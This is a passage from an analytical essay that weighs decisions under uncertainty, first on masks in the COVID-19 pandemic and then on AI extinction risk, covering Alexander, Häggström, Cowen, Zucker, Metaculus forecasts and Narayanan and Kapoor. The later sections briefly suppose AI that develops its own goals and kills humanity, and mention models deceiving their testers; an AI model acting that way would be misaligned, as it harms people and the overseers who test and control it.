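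Alexander acknowledges that 12 and 15 percent may both be much too high. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) asked 334 American physicians how likely preservation was to keep enough information in the brain for a future revival. The median answer was 25.5 percent, according to Gizmodo's *Neurosurgeons Are Weirdly Optimistic About Cryonics for Life Extension, Survey Finds*, which also reports that all three researchers work in cryonics. That estimate covers only whether the information is preserved. The chance of waking up is lower, because someone must also keep the body frozen, invent the means of revival and choose to use it.

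### Why health agencies advised against masks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, argued in *When Science Can't Help* that without a decisive experiment, the scientific verdict on cryonics is "Not proven", and anyone who takes that as a rejection has gone beyond the science. Alexander thinks health agencies made this mistake about masks.

Alexander first suspected the WHO and the CDC of lying to stop the public from buying masks that health workers needed. He gave up this theory when he found that the CDC had been advising against masks for ten years. He then proposed that the agencies wanted randomized controlled trials, which assign treatment by chance so that the treated and untreated groups should otherwise be alike. There were few good trials of masks. In Alexander's account, people in medicine treat "not proven to work in several gold-standard randomized controlled trials"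 as if it meant "it doesn't work".

An evidence review from the start of the pandemic fits this account fairly well. Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research, quickly updated its review of ways to slow respiratory viruses. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* explains that the reviewers excluded all evidence on masks except 14 randomized trials. Only one trial tested masks on the general public, and it was not about COVID-19. The combined results were not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them even if masks did nothing. The reviewers concluded that there was no firm evidence that masks work.

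That was a reasonable description of the trials, but it is easy to misread. A small trial can miss a real benefit, so its result may fit either no effect or a useful one. In that case, "no evidence of an effect" means that nobody knows whether there is one. It is not "evidence of no effect", which requires that researchers looked hard enough to have found a benefit and didn't. Alexander later made the same complaint about the phrase "no evidence" in the debate on AI.

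*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports that the WHO declined to recommend masks until June 2020, citing both the lack of community trials and a fear that masks would give people a false sense of security. If people in masks stopped keeping their distance, masks could make the epidemic worse. Gallant would also have to consider this risk, so the WHO was not simply demanding proof, as Goofus does.

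To show where the demand for trials can lead, Alexander cites a mock review of parachutes that Smith and Pell published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003. They pointed out that no randomized trial had shown parachutes to prevent death from falling, and suggested that anyone who insisted on such evidence should volunteer for a trial with placebo parachutes. Alexander thinks the real medical consensus on masks came from "pretty much the same process".

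The comparison is unfair to the doctors. People who fall from a plane without a parachute nearly always die, so a parachute's benefit is obvious without a trial. Any benefit from masks is far smaller, and depends on how people wear them and what else they do. A better comparison, from Smith and Pell's own paper, is hormone replacement therapy. Women who took it had less heart disease in observational studies, which compare people who chose a treatment with people who did not, but randomized trials then showed that it increased the risk. Before 2020, masks were more like hormone therapy than parachutes, because common sense and observational studies both supported them but could have been wrong.

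Alexander concedes much of this. He writes that doctors have often trusted common sense and got things badly wrong, sometimes killing thousands of people, and that they have to resist quacks who always have a plausible story. The drug hydroxychloroquine soon became another example during the pandemic. Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, recalls that the public pressed for it while leading scientists insisted on waiting for trials, which found no benefit and some harm. He complains that health authorities didn't hold masks to the same standard. One reply is that a drug can injure the person who takes it, whereas a mask mostly causes discomfort. This is better than the reply Alexander would give, that emergencies call for quicker decisions, because hydroxychloroquine was also an emergency decision.

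Alexander is wrong, however, that better trials would have required unethically exposing people without masks to disease. Researchers could have left everyone's exposure as it was and randomly chosen whom to encourage to wear a mask, as a Danish team was doing the month he published the essay.

### What the later trials found

*Effectiveness of Adding a Mask Recommendation to Other Public Health Measures*, by Bundgaard, Bundgaard and colleagues, describes the Danish trial, which ran in April and May 2020, when few people in Denmark wore masks. The researchers randomly assigned 6,024 adults either to a group that received 50 surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, or to a control group that received neither. After a month, 42 people in the mask group (1.8 percent) had caught the virus, compared with 53 in the control group (2.1 percent).

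The results were compatible with anything from a 46 percent reduction in infections to a 23 percent increase. They make a very large benefit to the wearer unlikely but don't show whether there is a moderate one. The trial also didn't test whether masks stop infected people from spreading the virus, which was a major reason for asking everyone to wear them.

Abaluck and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Bangladesh, covering 342,183 adults in 600 villages. They paired similar villages and randomly chose one of each pair for a campaign that handed out free masks, reminded people in public places to wear them, and enlisted local leaders to set an example. Because whole villages took part, the trial could also detect any protection masks gave to people other than the wearer. Mask wearing was 13 percent in the comparison villages and 42 percent in the campaign villages.

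The researchers took blood from people who reported symptoms and agreed to a test. Confirmed infections with symptoms were about 9 percent lower in the campaign villages, with a plausible range from an 18 percent reduction to no effect. Surgical masks reduced these infections by 11 percent and cloth masks by 6 percent, though the range for cloth masks included a 10 percent increase. In the campaign villages, 29 percent of people kept their distance from others, compared with 24 percent elsewhere, which did not support the WHO's fear that masks would create a false sense of security.

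In *A conversation with Jason Abaluck, Professor, Economics, Yale University School of Management*, Abaluck warns against concluding that masks reduce COVID by only 10 percent. The trial's campaign persuaded fewer than a third of people to start wearing masks, and he expects wider use to prevent more infections. If the benefit grew in proportion to mask use, universal use would cut infections by roughly 30 percent, but the trial can't show that it would.

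Even the 9 percent figure is disputed. *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* (Chikina, Pegden and Recht, 2022) found 1,106 cases in the comparison villages and 1,086 in the campaign villages, a difference of only 20. The rate was lower in the campaign villages because staff had enrolled about 13,600 more people there. The staff seeking consent knew which villages were getting masks and may have tried harder to enroll households in them.

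This is a real flaw, but it probably can't account for the whole effect. If masks did nothing and the villages were otherwise alike, the extra 13,600 people must have had almost no symptomatic infections, when the normal rate would have produced about 95. Chikina and colleagues accept that the extra people may be unlikely to have differed so much from everyone else. Their other objection is harder to answer. Only people who reported symptoms could have a blood test, and a campaign about COVID may have changed what people reported.

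In 2023 Cochrane again updated its review, *Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses*. Across nine trials with 276,917 participants, people in the mask groups had 5 percent fewer illnesses resembling flu or COVID, with a confidence interval from 16 percent fewer to 9 percent more. The authors concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference". *Association between face mask use and risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* quotes their warning that the true effect might differ from their estimate.

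Many commentators took the review as proof that masks don't work. Cochrane's *Statement on 'Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses' review* (2023) called this reading "inaccurate and misleading". Karla Soares-Weiser, editor-in-chief of the Cochrane Library, explained that the trials had tested campaigns to promote masks and that the results were inconclusive. She said the review could not establish whether wearing a mask reduces a person's risk. She also apologized for unclear wording in the summary and said that Cochrane would try to have it changed. In June 2024, after discussions with the authors, Cochrane dropped the plan.

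Soares-Weiser was right about what the trials could establish, but the review's wording contributed to commentators' misreading. Its conclusion is about "wearing masks", not campaigns to promote them, and it uses "little or no difference" for a range that includes 16 percent fewer illnesses.

Newer reviews have not settled the matter. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) considers the benefit of masks well established in controlled settings but finds the evidence from everyday life limited and mixed. In *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) examined 66 systematic reviews of masks with conflicting conclusions. They counted about 300 original studies, only 26 of them randomized trials. They criticize reviewers who discard all the observational studies and those who combine very different studies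 into one misleading average.

Most likely, masks give some protection when people wear them properly, and campaigns to get the public to wear them have had a small benefit or none that the trials could detect. This is less than Alexander hoped. He moves from a rough 80 percent chance that masks work to "an 80% chance of stopping a deadly pandemic", but masks could work without stopping one. *Face masks and COVID-19*, which argued in December 2020 for recommending masks, acknowledges that Hong Kong had several epidemics despite universal mask use since January of that year.

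### Recommending masks in early 2020

A disappointing result doesn't prove that recommending masks was a mistake, just as Trump's victory didn't prove Silver's forecast wrong. The agencies had to decide based on what they knew in early 2020. Alexander's 80 percent was a guess, but a much lower probability could still justify a recommendation.

On the invented scale used earlier, a pandemic is a loss of 100 and a minor precaution is a loss of 0.2. By April 2020 the pandemic had arrived, so only the value of masks was uncertain. Suppose that masks would avert 5 percent of the pandemic's loss, or 5 units, if they worked and do nothing if they didn't. Recommending them would be worthwhile if the chance that they worked was above 0.2 / 5, or 4 percent. A health agency could have put the chance higher than that without a randomized trial.

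The answer changes if masks could do harm. Suppose people who feel safe in masks take more risks, so that masks either reduce the loss by 5 or add 5 to it. Recommending masks is then worthwhile only if the chance that they help is above 52 percent. This is why medicine is right to demand strong evidence for drugs and hormone therapy, which can injure the patient. Alexander's 80 percent would still be enough, but the number now matters a great deal, and he offers little support for it.

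His argument for masks therefore depends on the harm being small. The WHO had suggested that masks could create a false sense of security, but the essay doesn't discuss this. Evidence that people in masks kept their distance at least as well came only after early 2020, from a trial in rural Bangladesh. Shortages were another possible harm. Alexander rejects the theory that the agencies lied to protect hospital supplies, but a shopper who bought a surgical mask in March 2020 might still have left a nurse without one. Cloth masks avoided this problem, and the phrase "silly cloth" in his essay suggests that he had them in mind. However, the Bangladesh trial later found weaker evidence for cloth masks than for surgical ones.

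Even so, recommending cloth masks in early 2020 was probably right. They cost little, and there were good reasons to think they would block some of the virus. An agency could have told the public that the evidence was uncertain, started a trial at the same time, and withdrawn the advice if trials found harm. A legal requirement to wear masks is harder to justify on the same evidence, because it has to be enforced and it overrides people who object.

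## The argument applied to AI risk

Alexander's 2020 essay never mentions AI. It comes closest in its last line, where he refers readers of Slate Star Codex to his review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book about existential risks. These are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Ord thinks the greatest of them over the next hundred years is AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Four months after the essay appeared, Häggström explicitly connected it to AI risk.

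### Häggström on being conservative

Häggström starts in 1939, when the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were trying to produce a nuclear chain reaction at Columbia University. Neither knew whether it would work. Szilard later recalled that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while he himself thought it conservative to assume success and take precautions. Häggström finds Szilard's view easier to understand, because the world had always managed without man-made chain reactions and success was therefore more likely to have consequences nobody had prepared for.

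Häggström calls Fermi a Goofus, but Fermi did have a probability in mind. Szilard also recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said 10 percent, and Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. On this account, Fermi's mistake was to round down a moderate probability.

Häggström's pandemic example comes from Sweden. In early March 2020, Norway's health authorities expected 25 percent of the population to be infected in the worst case, and Denmark's expected 10 to 15 percent. Johan Carlson, the head of Sweden's Public Health Agency, refused to go above 0.1 to 0.15 percent. In Sweden, which had about 10 million people, that meant at most 15,000 infections, while Norway's percentage would have meant 2.5 million. His reason was that this was the share diagnosed in Hubei, the Chinese province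 that includes Wuhan, and no other place had yet recorded a higher one.

This is a better example of Goofus than most of Alexander's own, because neighboring agencies answered much the same question at about the same time. Carlson assumed that no outcome could be worse than the worst one so far. He also treated a count of diagnosed cases as a count of everyone infected.

Häggström then accuses AI researchers of the same mistake. He defines superintelligence as something that vastly outperforms people across the full range of mental abilities. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, said he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Häggström thinks such dismissals rarely contain more than the observation that nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

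This is a little unfair to Ng. Someone can expect Mars to be crowded one day and still think it too early to do anything useful about it. In the decision rule, that means a precaution taken now would avert little of the loss, and it doesn't require the danger to be impossible.

Häggström has three answers to the objection that superintelligence is too far off to be urgent. First, he doubts that it is certain to be decades away. Second, even if it is, he thinks alignment, or giving AI goals that fit human ones, may take decades. Third, Popper's method of trial and error requires people to survive their errors, and they may not survive an error with a superintelligence. This last answer goes beyond Alexander's essay, since a health agency that was wrong about masks could change its advice. But Häggström doesn't give the probability that Gallant would need, and he concedes that the evidence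 is "fairly scant either way".

### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Alexander applied the argument to AI in 2023, in a dispute with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) argues that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras had any real idea of what would follow, and that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of AI either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also distrusts people who argue themselves into alarm, because he thinks destruction is easier to describe than a working future, so people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about AI.

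In his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduces this argument to the claim that nobody can predict anything about AI, and therefore it will be fine. He says people had long made the same mistake about timing, assuming advanced AI was far away because they had no idea when it would arrive.

Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what would happen, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring. He then considers three interpretations of Cowen's argument.

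Cowen may mean that new things almost never kill humanity, so the estimate should stay very low without strong evidence. Alexander replies that the answer depends on which past events one counts. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But more intelligent human species have succeeded earlier ones about a dozen times, and he says the earlier species always died out, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. His biology is doubtful, since some of those species may have evolved into their successors, but the example still shows that the choice of comparison needs to be justified. The sample of inventions is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count one that had killed everyone.

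Cowen may instead be counting scenarios. If extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, its chance might seem to be 1 percent. Alexander answers that the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in need of uranium, but adding friendly possibilities to the list doesn't make the ship safer. The scenarios are not equally likely or equally specific. Extinction also covers many scenarios, so twenty separate routes to it with a 1 percent chance each would add up to 20 percent.

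The last reading is that an unproven danger counts as zero. Alexander recalls that when people worried early on that the coronavirus might spread from person to person, doctors found no studies on the question and announced that there was "no evidence" of it. Dismissing the danger from AI because it is unproven repeats Goofus's mistake about masks.

At the time, Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 percent, and stressed that this meant a good outcome was more likely. He asked whether Cowen's "distant possibility" meant 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander took from a survey of AI researchers. He had made the same demand of journalists in 2020.

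Alexander's own rule for ignorance, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance, is less convincing. A person could be equally ignorant about whether AI will cause extinction, bring lasting prosperity or come to very little, and giving each outcome a 50 percent chance adds up to 150 percent. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities, and Alexander objects when Cowen's reasoning seems to do the same. Total ignorance therefore supports neither optimism nor a high estimate of the risk.

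Alexander admits that he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, but the parts of Cowen's post that he doesn't quote contain one. Cowen anticipates the question of whether anyone would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. He argues that people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and that with AI they at least get something in return. He expects immense benefits, including help with other existential risks, and fears that waiting would let China take the lead. Much as Gallant might, he rejects delay as a precaution but supports work on alignment, some of which he has funded.

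But this version relies on Cowen's forecasts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that American leadership in AI will matter, and that international cooperation will fail. If nobody can foresee the future of AI, he can't foresee these things either. And even if change is unavoidable, it may be possible to slow it. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* (2023) opens with a quotation about a civilization that "turns away from the challenge of dealing with more… intelligence", but such a civilization might only want more time to prepare.

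In May, Cowen gave more weight to the drawbacks of acting. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that people worried about AI must make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. Under the decision rule, the lack of certainty is not an objection to acting, but the loss of freedom is.

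### Zucker and the forecasts for 2050

Zucker calls Alexander's 2020 essay "canonical" and applies it directly to AI. His own essay is undated but probably from 2024 or later, since it describes Aaronson as a former OpenAI employee. Zucker thinks the catchphrase "nothing ever happens" is a reasonable default, because most predicted catastrophes don't arrive, but that it fails for events without a good precedent. He also criticizes people who say only that nobody knows, because they avoid being wrong by never committing to a view.

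For probabilities, Zucker turns to Metaculus. Aaronson and another computer scientist, Boaz Barak, had described five possible futures, and 269 forecasters estimated which one the world would be in by 2050:

| Future | What happens | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Progress stalls, and AI matters about as much as nuclear power | 10 percent |
| Futurama | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, mostly for the better | 30 percent |
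| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology, but governments and companies use it to hold on to power | 30 percent |
| Singularia | AI improves itself, develops its own goals and is benevolent | 18 percent |
| Paperclipalypse | AI improves itself, and its goals lead to human extinction | 12 percent |

Zucker argues that the right response depends on these numbers. Regulation hardly matters if AI fizzles, but it could determine whether we get Futurama or AI-Dystopia. If AI starts to improve itself, safety requirements and slower development might still help. Zucker's argument is more careful than Alexander's claim that accurate prediction becomes almost superfluous.

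In a footnote, however, Zucker writes that even a very low probability of either bad future would justify trying to make AI fizzle by political means, though this may be impossible. This argument leaves out the benefits that would be lost. A forced fizzle would also prevent the two good futures, to which the same forecasters gave a combined probability of 48 percent.

Häggström and Zucker cite Alexander's essay, while other writers have compared AI with the early pandemic without citing it. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, from June 2020, recalls a late-February Metaculus forecast that gave the virus a 19 percent chance of spreading to billions of people. Its author saw this as an opportunity to learn what facing an existential risk would feel like. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* warns that people can forecast a narrow measure well and still picture the world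 wrongly, like someone who predicts full hospitals but imagines everyone still going to restaurants.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made the most detailed comparison in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. That should give people time to learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that the pandemic offered the same chances and most institutions wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but failed to adapt its lessons to a virus that spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, but most didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing.

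A virus that spreads around the world in weeks is a poor model for a change that takes years. But governments had ignored many years of expert warnings about coronaviruses and failed to buy even basic supplies, and that part of the comparison doesn't depend on speed. A later comment under Krakovna's post offers some hope, since governments generally acted faster against the Omicron variant.

### Can anyone estimate the risk?

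In February 2020, coronavirus forecasters had case counts, earlier epidemics and the virus itself to study. AI has never come close to wiping out humanity, so estimates of that risk depend on disputed arguments about what goals future systems will have and whether people could stop them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that we have neither a record of similar events nor a well-tested theory from which to estimate the probability of AI extinction. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that they can judge such a rare event. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly recommends dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence, and argues that focusing on existential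 risk distracts from the harm AI already does.

The estimates certainly vary widely:

| Source | Estimate of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Dean Ball, according to Zucker | Under 1 percent |
| Median AI researcher, as cited by Alexander in 2023 | 5 to 10 percent |
| Metaculus, according to Zucker | 12 percent |
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | About 10 percent within a century |
| Alexander, 2023 | 33 percent |
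| Zvi Mowshowitz, according to Zucker | About 70 percent |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Zucker | Near 99 percent |

The figures don't all cover the same period or outcome, but those differences can't explain a range from under 1 percent to 99 percent. Experts who disagreed this much about a virus would expect their estimates to converge within weeks as new data came in.

Gallant replies that a government can't avoid the question by refusing to use a number, because if it takes no precautions, it is acting as if the risk were below the break-even probability. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's response to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to labeling a risk "speculative" and then giving it low priority, and to putting off preparing for a risk until it is immediate. Both habits resemble Goofus's.

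Narayanan and Kapoor still favor acting, through policies that would be useful under many different forecasts. They expect more time to adjust than many of their critics do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI spreads slowly in areas where safety matters. Their evidence includes about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime. The AI Futures Project disputes that advanced AI would spread so slowly.

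The recent record of AI forecasts gives some support to people who expect shorter AI timelines. You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent, and specialists 24.6 percent, to the results that AI later achieved on four benchmarks. The same advances can raise scores on all four benchmarks, so this is weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

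The missed forecasts still count against anyone who dismissed the danger because they thought powerful AI was far away, as Ng did in 2015. These misses are much weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether people can control it.

### What slowing down would cost

Alexander replies to Cowen that uncertainty doesn't make AI safe, but he doesn't calculate whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts several things as slowing down, including shifting people and money from very large models to other projects, and halting certain kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe.

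On the scale used earlier, where the catastrophe is a loss of 100, the probability needed to justify a policy depends on the policy. Suppose that safety testing costs 0.05 and averts a tenth of the loss. It breaks even at a probability of 0.5 percent, so nearly everyone in the table should support it. Suppose that a general slowdown also averts a tenth but delays benefits, a loss of 1. It breaks even at 10 percent, which is close to several of the estimates. These numbers are invented, but people would likely have to agree on the probability of catastrophe before they could agree on a real slowdown.

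Cowen's worry about China complicates the calculation and points to a weakness similar to one in Alexander's mask argument. If a slowdown has a one-in-three chance of adding as much risk as it would otherwise have removed, its break-even probability rises from 10 to 30 percent. Alexander's 33 percent estimate would then barely justify a slowdown, and the Metaculus estimate would not.

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that delayed benefits still arrive, while extinction is permanent. This is a strong argument for accepting some delay, but people who die waiting for a cure never benefit from it. Calling extinction infinitely bad doesn't help, because it would make any precaution worthwhile at any probability above zero, including two precautions that contradict each other. Alexander's argument is more useful when the probability is moderate and the loss is finite, because a precaution's drawbacks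 can then still count against it.

### False alarms that nobody can recognize

People could see within a year that Ebola had not reached a million cases, but a warning about AI may have no such deadline. If nothing happens, the person who gave it can say that the danger is still coming or that precautions prevented it, so a slowdown may continue long after a lockdown would have ended. AI Impacts notes that halting work until it is safe might permanently end some systems.

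Critics think some false alarms have already happened. Alexander describes their argument in a passage that readers of Astral Codex Ten have debated. According to the argument, safety advocates worried about AI trained with 10²³ calculations, then about AI trained with 10²⁴, and both turned out to be safe. This is weaker evidence against the danger than it looks, because if there is a dangerous level and nobody knows where it is, a careful person will probably warn too early several times. But someone who is wrong about the whole danger would have the same record, so we can't tell from the early warnings which of the two is right.

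Even when a forecast has a date, the outcome may reveal little about whose probability was better. If one forecaster gives human extinction in the next decade a 10 percent chance and another gives it 1 percent, they give survival 90 and 99 percent, so survival would favor the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Zucker's preferred remedy is prediction markets, but Zucker concedes that nobody can collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction, and Metaculus has to ask its forecasters to state their true beliefs.

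The best reply is to test the steps of the argument. Forecasters can predict when AI will be able to do a certain kind of research, or how often a model will deceive its testers, and others can score the predictions. Governments can also attach conditions to a precaution, such as an expiry date or a test result that would end it. If AI kept improving while its behavior in such tests grew more reliable, the case for a slowdown would weaken.
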